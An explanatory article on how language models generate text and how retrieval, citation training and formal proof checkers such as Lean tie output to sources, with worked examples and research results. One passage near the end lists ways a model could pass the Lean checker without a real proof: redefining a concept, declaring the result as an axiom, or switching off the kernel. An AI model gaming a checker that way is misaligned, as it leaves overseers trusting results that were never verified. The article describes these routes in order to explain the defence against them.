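# Grounded and self-monitoring generative models: how they are built, why developers adopt or avoid them, and how they compare with pattern-based generation

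## What is pattern-based generation, and what would it mean for a model to be aware of its output?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media resembling the examples in its training data. The most widely used kind is the large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. In pattern-based generation, a model continues patterns learned in training without looking anything up or separately checking the result. Researchers and companies have tried additions such as document search, links to simulators and proof checkers, confidence estimates, and a second pass over the draft. What each one adds depends on what pattern-based generation already includes.

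### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how a model generates one token. The model turns each token in the text into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of processing blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in relevant information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" in a passage about mud and fish comes to represent the side of a river. Another layer combines this information and adds associated information from the weights, the numbers set during training. At the end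 of the stack, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). The program then samples a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again.

The weights come from two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Facts that recur in the text are stored in the weights as parametric knowledge. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call a model that relies on this knowledge alone a parametric model, as opposed to one that queries a search engine or another tool while answering.

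Post-training comes next. In its classic form, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Many recent systems also train on mathematics and programming problems, where software can reward a correct result. Post-training shifts the probabilities a great deal, but the model still writes in the same loop, and the software that graded its training answers is not running when a user asks a question.

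Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the text prompt. The network that removes the noise was trained by predicting the noise that developers had added to pictures. Diffusion models work on the whole picture at once instead of token by token, but they also finish without comparing the result with anything outside the model.

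### Why no step checks the answer

Suppose someone asks a parametric model when the iron footbridge in Tarnbury opened. The town and bridge are invented, but say a county record gives the true year as 1893. The model has written "It opened in" and, if we treat a year as one token, now assigns a probability of 0.34 to 1887, 0.27 to 1893, and a little to each of many other years. About one draw in three returns 1887. When that happens, the loop appends "1887" to the context, and the model conditions later tokens on it just as it does on the user's question. A likely continuation is that the town built the bridge for Queen Victoria's Golden Jubilee, which did fall in 1887 and makes the wrong date more convincing.

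None of the operations in that story takes the county record as an input or produces "true" or "false" as an output. If the draw had returned 1893, the operations would have been the same.

The figure of 0.34 can look like a check, but it is a probability about text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, point out that training collapses everything that makes a continuation likely into one score, with truth and belief in the same heap as tone, mood and familiarity. Phrasing muddies it further. If the model spreads its probability over "It opened in 1893", "The bridge dates from 1893" and a dozen other wordings, each sentence scores low even where the date is not in doubt. The score may still carry some information about truth, and how much is a matter for measurement. (Why training leaves a model readier to write a date than "I don't know" is a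 separate question, about what developers reward.)

### Four senses of "aware"

People who ask whether a model is aware of what it produces may have any of several things in mind. At least four of them are testable:

- It can point to a source. Asked about the footbridge, the system produces the passage from the county record, and the passage really does support the date.
- Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Some score, whether the model states it or researchers read it from the probabilities, runs higher for the dates it gets right than for those it gets wrong.
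- It reports its own internal state. "I was torn between two years" counts only if the split between the two years caused the sentence. Human writing is full of people voicing doubt, so a model can produce those words with no such split behind them. Experimenters can test this by altering the internal state and watching whether the report follows.
- It acts on any of these. It searches when its confidence is low, declines to answer, words the answer as a guess, or rewrites the draft.

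None of these senses of awareness requires consciousness. Each is a relation between an output and something an experimenter can examine: a document, a tally of right and wrong answers, the model's internal activations, or what the system does next. Yona and colleagues likewise use "metacognition" without implying consciousness, to mean being aware of one's own uncertainty and acting on it. A system can also have one kind of awareness without another. For example, it could cite a sound passage for every answer but attach worthless confidence scores, or produce highly accurate confidence scores but ignore them and answer every question.

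### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

Confidence scores can be good in two different ways, and a model can have either without the other.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If the model is perfectly calibrated, then for every p, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in four of the six right-wrong pairs, so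 the AUROC is about 0.67.

Yona and colleagues illustrate the gap between calibration and discrimination with a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones because they are all tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A reader can expect 40 errors in 100 answers but can't use the scores to find them.

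A model can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers while being poorly calibrated. If it gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one, it is far too confident in its errors, yet its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off between the two values would remove every mistake. A system meant to abstain from its bad answers therefore needs discrimination above all. Users need calibration to judge whether an answer is safe enough to act on.

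### The dispute over "pattern"

Calling a model a continuer of patterns leaves open what kind of patterns they are, and researchers disagree sharply about that. The classic sceptical argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M, the set of pairs (e, i) that link expressions e to the communicative intents i people use them to convey. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Intents concern things outside language. A model trained only to predict strings is given e but never i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn M, however much text it is trained on.

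Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns. It taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other person sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with a stock compliment because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the imitation fails. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a model of that time, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

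That reply is dated, but a sensible answer from a current model would not by itself refute them, because plenty of text mentions sticks and bears. They suggest tests that would provide stronger evidence. One is to train a model on Java code alone, without any program's inputs or outputs, and ask it to execute a program. Another is to train it on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then ask how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They grant that these tests look unfair, but their point is that the training data lacks exactly what the tests require.

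*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument into a wider critique of large models. It coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model, which it describes as stitching together linguistic forms according to statistics about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper also says that generated text is not grounded in any model of the world. This claim differs from the one about intents because it concerns what is inside the network, which researchers can examine.

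Beckmann and Queloz make the fullest recent case that examining models' internals yields evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view. Their premise is that we can learn little about how a model meets its training objective from the objective alone. Training a network to predict the next token across millions of documents rewards it for linking "San Francisco's most famous landmark" with other descriptions of the same bridge. They cite an experiment by Templeton and colleagues (2024) on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which isolated an internal direction, or "feature", for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature became active for descriptions in several languages and for pictures, and its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present. When the experimenters fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the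 bridge. So the feature helps produce the output and does not merely correlate with it. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that models link such concepts into facts and sometimes find compact principles behind those facts, but they concede that models use shallow word-sequence heuristics as well. They also acknowledge that the method used to find these features is disputed.

Zimmerman and colleagues challenge the view that models use only surface statistics by testing their behaviour. They described invented languages to several models in plain English, without example sentences, and chose rules for which familiar word statistics would often favour the wrong output. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Most of the models were well behind the current frontier, because the experimenters wanted systems close to pure next-token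 prediction, and the preprint covers only part of a planned suite of 14 rules. They claim an existence proof of abstraction, which is enough to answer the surface-statistics view, and explicitly do not claim human-like understanding.

Good prediction does not always come with a good internal model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the network design behind nearly all LLMs) on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of force vectors, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics would easily learn to predict forces. The forces it predicted were wrong, and they implied a law of gravity that looked nothing like Newton's and changed between subsets of the data.

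Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the original set-up, which had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins with random starting values. The model therefore began with no information about which positions were close together. With continuous coordinates, some noise in the training contexts, and a window limited to the immediate past, a transformer did form representations of Newtonian force. With a long window, it fitted ellipses to the whole path, as Kepler had. Both experiments used orbits, so they transfer to LLMs only loosely, but they show that two networks can both predict well with quite different internal representations.

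Accurate predictions alone don't show that a network has learned a model of the world, so stricter criteria are needed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that a lookup table can predict tic-tac-toe perfectly without anything one would call a model of the game. They require that some simple function, such as a linear one, recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activations. For the model to count as learned, no equally simple function may recover the same state directly from the input. This second condition matters because word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear map of things like countries and their capitals.

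The two camps therefore ask for different evidence. Defenders of internal models want states that track the subject matter, pass tests like these, and change the output when someone alters them. Bender and Koller want a link from word to thing, learned without training data that supplies it, and they deny from the outset that internal representations are meanings. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) comes closest to their photograph test. It reports that embeddings from text models map onto embeddings from vision models closely enough to retrieve visual concepts. A sceptic will still ask how the mapping was fitted, because fitting it on labelled pairs would supply the link that the test withholds.

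Part of this disagreement is about the definition of "meaning", which experiments cannot settle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the parrot argument works only if meaning depends on reference to things outside language. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) presents a rival view, that meaning lies in how internal states relate to one another, so a model's training objective cannot show whether meaning is present. The argument from form is also limited in scope. Bender and Koller exempted systems whose data goes beyond form, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warned that the argument supports no strong prediction about models with additional training on labels or images. Most commercial chatbots now have training of that kind.

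On the empirical part, evidence since 2025 favours the reply that surface statistics alone do not explain what LLMs do. But a network's internal model of a subject does not check what the network writes about it. Claude made a false statement when its bridge feature was turned up high enough. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) adds that a network learns the human picture of the world from text, not the world itself. That picture would include whatever people commonly get wrong. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) agrees that even very advanced models are still not bound to truth, but argues that the parrot metaphor is no longer useful, partly because people who believe it may underestimate the systems and the risks of using them.

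## How does retrieval tie an answer to documents, and how often does the tie hold?

The model that misdated the Tarnbury footbridge never received the county record. The most common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages that look relevant and gives them to the model before or while it writes. The record then becomes an input, but the answer may still not follow from it, which causes most of the failures described below.

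### From question to passage to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their system works in five steps, and most later systems follow the same outline:

1. Split the documents. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages, 21 million in all.
2. Embed each passage. A neural network called the document encoder turns passage z into a vector d(z), a list of numbers that serves as its position on a map of topics.
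3. Index the vectors, so that a search program can find close matches without comparing a question with all 21 million.
4. Fetch the top k. A second encoder turns the question x into a vector q(x), and the program returns the k passages with the highest inner product d(z)·q(x). During training, k was 5 or 10.
5. Generate. The program joins the question to a retrieved passage, and a language model writes the answer y from the combined text.

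The probability of an answer is then a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), with p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z)·q(x))

Suppose the search for the footbridge returns two passages. The county record has an inner product of 8.85 with the question, and a tourist leaflet that dwells on Queen Victoria's Jubilee has 8.00. Taking exponentials and normalising gives them weights of 0.70 and 0.30. With the record in front of it, the model gives 1893 a probability of 0.90. With the leaflet, it gives 1893 only 0.20. So

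p(1893 | x) = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69

which is well above the 0.27 that the model assigned from its weights alone. If the wrong year, 1887, gets 0.04 from the record and 0.60 from the leaflet, its total is about 0.21. But swap the two retrieval weights and 1893 falls to 0.41 while 1887 rises to 0.43. The weights measure how well a passage matches the question, and nothing in the formula measures whether the passage is true.

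For longer answers, Lewis and colleagues tried two versions. One keeps a single passage fixed for the whole answer and then sums over the passages. The other sums over the passages at every token, so one answer can draw on several of them. A simpler arrangement, now common, puts all k passages into one prompt, and the model's attention layers weigh them. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with five passages.

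Lewis and colleagues' RAG system gave exactly the expected answer to 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, did so for 34.5%. The RAG system's generator had only 400 million parameters, not counting the encoders and the index.

### Where retrieval can enter

*REALM* (2020) brings retrieval in at the earliest possible point, during pre-training. The program hides some tokens in a sentence, fetches documents that might help, and has the model predict the hidden tokens from both. Nobody has to label which documents are relevant, because the prediction itself supplies the signal. If s(z) is a passage's retrieval score, differentiating the logarithm of the weighted sum gives

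∂ log p(y | x) / ∂s(z) = p(z | x) × [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1]

A passage that makes the right answer more likely than the current average gets a positive gradient, so training raises its score. In the footbridge example, the gradient is about +0.21 for the county record and about −0.21 for the leaflet.

The drawback is that REALM has to rebuild its index periodically, because the stored vectors go out of date whenever training changes the document encoder. Lewis and colleagues froze the document encoder, trained only the question encoder and the generator, and still beat REALM on Natural Questions by 44.5% to 40.4%. Some of that margin may be due to REALM's training, since the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes later experiments that found REALM insufficiently trained.

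At the other end of the process, retrieval can act on the finished probabilities. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a datastore that pairs the model's internal vector for each stretch of text with the token that came next. While writing, their kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbour language model) finds the stored stretches closest to the current one and blends their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

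p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

p_kNN weights each neighbour's token in proportion to exp(−distance), and λ is the weight given to p_kNN in the blend. If p_kNN assigns 0.80 to 1893, the footbridge's true date, and λ is 0.25, the probability of that date rises from 0.27 to 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.27 ≈ 0.40.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Without further training, the blend cut perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, even though the neighbours came from text the model had already trained on. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement without retrieval, by combining the outputs of two layers of the same network. A better score from a system with a datastore is therefore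 weak evidence that the datastore's contents caused the improvement.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) introduced RETRO, which sits between these two. RETRO adds layers to the network that let the model attend to retrieved text. It divides the input into chunks and fetches neighbours for each one. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) explains that when the model predicts a token, it can attend only to neighbours of the previous chunk, because the current one is unfinished. Searching once per chunk takes far less compute than searching at every token, and *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) credits this choice with making a datastore of trillions of tokens practical.

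REALM needs its own pre-training, RETRO needs extra layers, and kNN-LM needs access to the model's internal vectors and full output distribution. Putting retrieved passages in the prompt needs none of this, because the model processes them like any other prompt text, with the same weights and layers.

Search as a tool works for the same reason. The model writes a query as ordinary tokens, and outside software recognises it, pauses generation, runs the search, and appends the results to the context. In *BELIEFRAG* (2026), for example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b writes the queries and the final answer, while surrounding code does the retrieval. The model must have learned to write sensible queries and read the results, and some systems, such as Self-RAG, also train it to decide when to search. But these skills come from training, and a developer can add search to somebody else's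 model without changing its internals.

### Moving facts out of the weights

All of these methods leave the model's parametric knowledge in place, so the model has two sources of facts, its parameters and the documents. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to stop the model from memorising facts.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a small model to annotate Wikipedia with database lookups, such as a request for Napoleon's birth date followed by the date itself. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. They then pre-trained a language model on the annotated text but left the returned values out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the model was trained to write the lookups but not to memorize the values. To test it, they had it write biographies and measured the share of individual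 claims that a trusted source supported. With 382 million parameters, it scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and training text, and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

That database could hold only facts of the form "entity, relation, value". Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the triples with free-form snippets, about 240 million of them from Wikipedia. Their model doesn't spell out its query in words either. When it emits a special marker, the program takes the network's internal vector at that point, finds the closest key in the index, and splices the matching snippet into the text. The table compares 360-million-parameter models that trained on the same text, with and without ordinary RAG, in percent correct:

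| Model | TriviaQA (general trivia) | PopQA (obscure subjects) | SimpleQA Verified (hard short facts) | T-REx (completing a statement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Standard with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Ordinary RAG scored higher on two of the four tests, and by a wide margin on T-REx. Its retriever was fairly basic, matching keywords and returning four passages, so a better one might have narrowed the gap on the other two. Combining the methods gave the highest score in every column, though by only 0.1 points on T-REx.

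Feldman and colleagues also tested whether the facts were still stored in the model's weights. With the database switched off, Co-LMLM's score on TriviaQA dropped from 36.9% to 9.2%, half the standard model's score without a database. Developers can therefore remove a fact by deleting its database entry, without retraining the model.

They also point out that a score of 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is similar to GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The result is less surprising because the benchmark is designed to measure knowledge stored in a model's weights, so the comparison is between a tiny model with a huge database and large models that rely on their weights alone. Both experiments used models far smaller than any commercial assistant and mostly tested Wikipedia-style facts. *KARLA* (2026) takes a related approach for organisations that already have a knowledge base, generating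 the training data from it.

Two other memory designs resemble retrieval but don't ground answers in the sense used here. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that uses the last few tokens to look up a vector in a very large table, then scales that vector down if it clashes with the context. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat a baseline with equal parameters and compute by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct stock phrases and names.

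Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple sorted 3.2 billion documents into a tree of topics and trained a separate block of parameters for each branch (*Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, 2025). To answer a question, the model adds only the blocks along that question's path through the tree. A 160-million-parameter model using 18 million parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. The benefit was greatest for rare facts. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 83% on the atomic numbers of the elements mentioned least in its training text.

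Both designs fetch learned parameters. These may make a model more accurate, but they include no passage that would show a reader where the date came from.

### Training a model to cite, and scoring the citations

A RAG system retrieves passages, but it must also match each claim to a passage that supports it. *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding* (Ye and Sun, 2024) describes AGREE, a Google method that trains models to do this. For each question, a retriever finds passages and the base model drafts several answers without citations. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which assesses whether one text supports another, then checks each sentence of the drafts against the passages. It adds a citation if it finds a supporting passage and otherwise leaves the sentence uncited. Ye and Sun fine-tune the base model on the drafts with the highest average support.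 They also train it to identify which of its own sentences lack support.

After each draft, the program searches again using the sentences flagged as unsupported as queries, and the model writes a new answer with the extra passages. If every sentence has support, the program instead fetches more passages for the original question. Across five datasets, three of which were not used in training, AGREE grounded its answers substantially better than prompting the model to cite or adding citations afterwards, often by more than 30% in relative terms.

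The two standard scores are citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, and citation recall, the share of all statements that have a supporting citation. If an answer has four statements and five citations, and four of those citations support three of the statements, precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.75. Researchers usually use an NLI model to judge whether a citation supports its statement. This makes large tests practical, but a method like AGREE, which also uses an NLI model to pick its training examples, could learn that model's errors as well as its correct judgements.

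High scores can also come from citing the wrong things. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the part the user asked about. An average over citations would include those five but not reflect the missing one.

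### Four ways the tie breaks

The most obvious failure is a search that misses the right passage. Feldman and colleagues sampled 100 of Co-LMLM's answers on PopQA and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the model searched at the right moment but retrieved the wrong fact, and in 12 it never searched for the needed fact. Asked who directed the film *The Photo*, for example, it retrieved a cinematographer and then a photography magazine. Forcing a lookup before every answer helped only partly, since on the full test it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

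A RAG system can answer correctly even when its search fails. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was still right 11.8% of the time when none of the passages it retrieved contained the answer. A system that can only copy from its passages would score zero in those cases. But this also means that some of a RAG system's correct answers depend little or not at all on retrieval.

The choice of documents matters as much as the search. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested medical question answering with several document collections, scoring answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 22.49 over seven datasets without retrieval, 22.88 with one collection and 21.94 with another. The first collection, which came from the biomedical question set BioASQ, raised the score on BioASQ's own test from 36.34 to 40.24 but lowered it on MedQuAD,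 another medical set, from 30.51 to 27.02. Word overlap is a crude measure of whether medical advice is right, and an average doesn't show whether the search was poor or the model made poor use of good results.

That second possibility, that the model ignores a good passage, accounted for only one error out of 45 in Feldman and colleagues' sample. But they had trained their model specifically to copy what it retrieves. Ordinary models lack this training, and Zhao and colleagues observed that small ones with RAG often struggle to use the passages they retrieve and can get distracted by irrelevant ones.

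A model can also ignore a passage for only part of its answer. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the first token of the title. After that, no passage had much more influence than the others. Given only "The Sun", the same language model without retrieval completed the title from memory. Relying on memory did no harm in this case because it agreed with the passage.

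The retrieved document and the model's memory don't always agree. Suppose the search works perfectly and returns only the county record, which gives the year as 1893, but the model has seen 1887 so often in training that it still assigns that year a probability of 0.50 and 1893 only 0.45. Improving the retriever can't fix this, because the error arises in p(y | x, z). There is also no simple rule for which source the model should follow. It should follow the document when its memory is stale, but keep to a well-established fact when the document is out of date or someone has tampered with it.

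Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the index could update their system's answers, so its documents could override its weights at least some of the time. Their generator was small by current standards and had been fine-tuned with retrieval, so the result is a poor guide to what a large chatbot would do when its documents and weights conflict. Moving facts out of the weights avoids much of the problem because fewer facts remain there to conflict with the documents. Co-LMLM still falls back on its weights when its database has no close enough match.

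The hardest failure to spot is a citation that supports an answer the model had already reached without the document, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. For example, a model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that says so. The citation is correct and looks the same as one from a model that used the document. Wallat and colleagues therefore distinguish correctness from faithfulness. A citation is faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Two tests follow from this definition. Changing the relevant fact in the document should change the answer or what it is based on, and adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same.

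Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them into other documents without any supporting context, and asked the same questions again. The model repeated the original phrase in 63–70% of cases. When it did, it cited the doctored document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

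Their abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", but that figure is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in one condition, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment is good evidence that matching words can attract a citation without support. It is weaker evidence that the model writes its answer before looking for support, because a model could read its documents properly, answer from them, and still add a superfluous citation to a planted phrase. The experiment also covers only one model, from 2024. Still, the set-up that Cohere recommended gives some reason to suspect this order, since the model first predicts which documents to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and only then writes one with them.

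### Audits of deployed assistants

Laboratory tests use fixed questions and document collections. When a deployed assistant uses the open web to answer questions about that day's news, all four failures can occur together. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of this kind with the BBC. According to its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists assessed more than 3,000 responses.

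The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common cause, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of responses. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that 81% of responses had some problem when minor faults are included.

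These averages combine products that differed widely. The EBU found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's responses and in fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. If the four assistants contributed equal numbers of responses, the other three averaged about 17%. Such a large gap between products of the same period suggests that much of the sourcing trouble came from how Google had built Gemini, and that retrieval need not cause it so often.

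The audit has limits as a measure of how closely answers are tied to documents. The journalists could judge whether a source supported a claim but not whether the assistant had used it, so the 31% measures correctness and does not measure post-rationalisation. The journalists also had a stake in the result, since they work for the kind of organisation whose reporting the assistants misattributed. News is also a demanding subject because its facts change daily, so the error rates may not carry over to subjects such as chemistry.

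These results may not carry over to current assistants either. An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of responses. ASIS International puts the later figure at 37%, which must refer to the BBC's own part of the audit, since the rate across all the broadcasters was 45%. That is a sizeable improvement within a year, and the companies have released several generations of models since. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the EBU and its members want to repeat the audit on a rolling basis.

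## Can a generator be tied to a simulator, a world model or a formal checker?

A search engine can give a model the county record on the Tarnbury footbridge, but nothing in a RAG system tests whether the model's answer follows from that record. Stricter tests exist for some kinds of output. A computer can run a program, a proof checker can check each step of a proof, and a planner can reject a move that breaks the rules of a puzzle. A robot can compare the state a model predicted with what its camera records a moment later. None of these tests would establish when the footbridge opened, and where they do apply, they guarantee something narrower than a correct answer.

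### Running code and checking proofs

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tested. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function passes a test suite containing only 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong about 1900.

A proof can cover every input. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, mathematicians write both the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from earlier theorems. Take a toy theorem about natural numbers: if b < a, then a − b + b = a. A language model given this statement might go through the following loop:

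1. Generate. The draft applies a library theorem that gives a − b + b = a whenever b ≤ a, and hands it the assumption b < a.
2. Check. Lean rejects the draft with a type mismatch, because the theorem needs b ≤ a and the draft supplied b < a. The second obviously implies the first, but Lean accepts no unstated step.
3. Return the error. The surrounding program pastes the failed code, the line and the message into a new prompt, as *Prover Agent* (2025) does. The repair prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) adds advice for each kind of error. For a type mismatch, the model should compare the expected and actual types. For an unfinished goal, it should prove whatever the message displays.
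4. Retry. The model inserts a step that turns b < a into b ≤ a, and the kernel accepts the proof.

The model still writes by predicting tokens, but on the second attempt its context includes a fact from an outside source about the draft.

A formal checker's error messages seem to be of little use to a model that has not been trained to use them. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made about 260,000 broken proofs from 39,492 working ones, for example by swapping one theorem for a similar one. They then gave models a broken proof with Lean's error message and allowed one attempt at repair. A general model with 4 billion parameters fixed 1.1% of the test cases before training on such repairs and 27.4% afterward. A specialist prover eight times its size fixed 26.8%. However, the deliberate errors may not resemble the mistakes that models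 make by themselves.

Frontier models get much more out of Lean when they can keep trying. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind maintains, reports how many of 100 fixed statements each model proved:

| Model | One attempt, no tools | Several turns with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |

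The error messages explain only part of the models' success. Runs with several turns, which could cost up to $100 per problem, also gave the models more attempts and more computation. Half of the statements are research theorems that people have already proved, and most of the others are simple tests, so a model may also be reproducing an argument from its training data and only have to write it in Lean.

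Open problems remove that last worry. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 unsolved conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt each and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, and the other four models settled none. Astra's other 66 attempts reached the limit without a verified proof. A checker is useful largely because it makes such failures clear. A model writing in plain English could have ended all 66 attempts with a plausible but wrong proof, and a mathematician would have had to find the error in each.

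A model might also pass the checker without proving the conjecture, by redefining a concept so that the conjecture becomes trivial, declaring the result as an axiom, or switching off the kernel while its code compiles. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore grade submissions with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the statement and all its definitions to match a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel in a separate container. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox around it.

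The check can catch errors that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, an automated prover from Harmonic, put into Lean. The mathematicians later noticed that a map in ChatGPT's draft lacked the property the argument needed, which puzzled them because the formal proof had already passed. When they translated the Lean code back into English, they found that Aristotle had replaced the map with one that worked.

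### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks the proof against a formal statement that somebody has to write. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can take an account below zero, and a programmer represents balances as natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 50 − 80 = 0, and the theorem holds for every withdrawal. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the bank prevents overdrafts.

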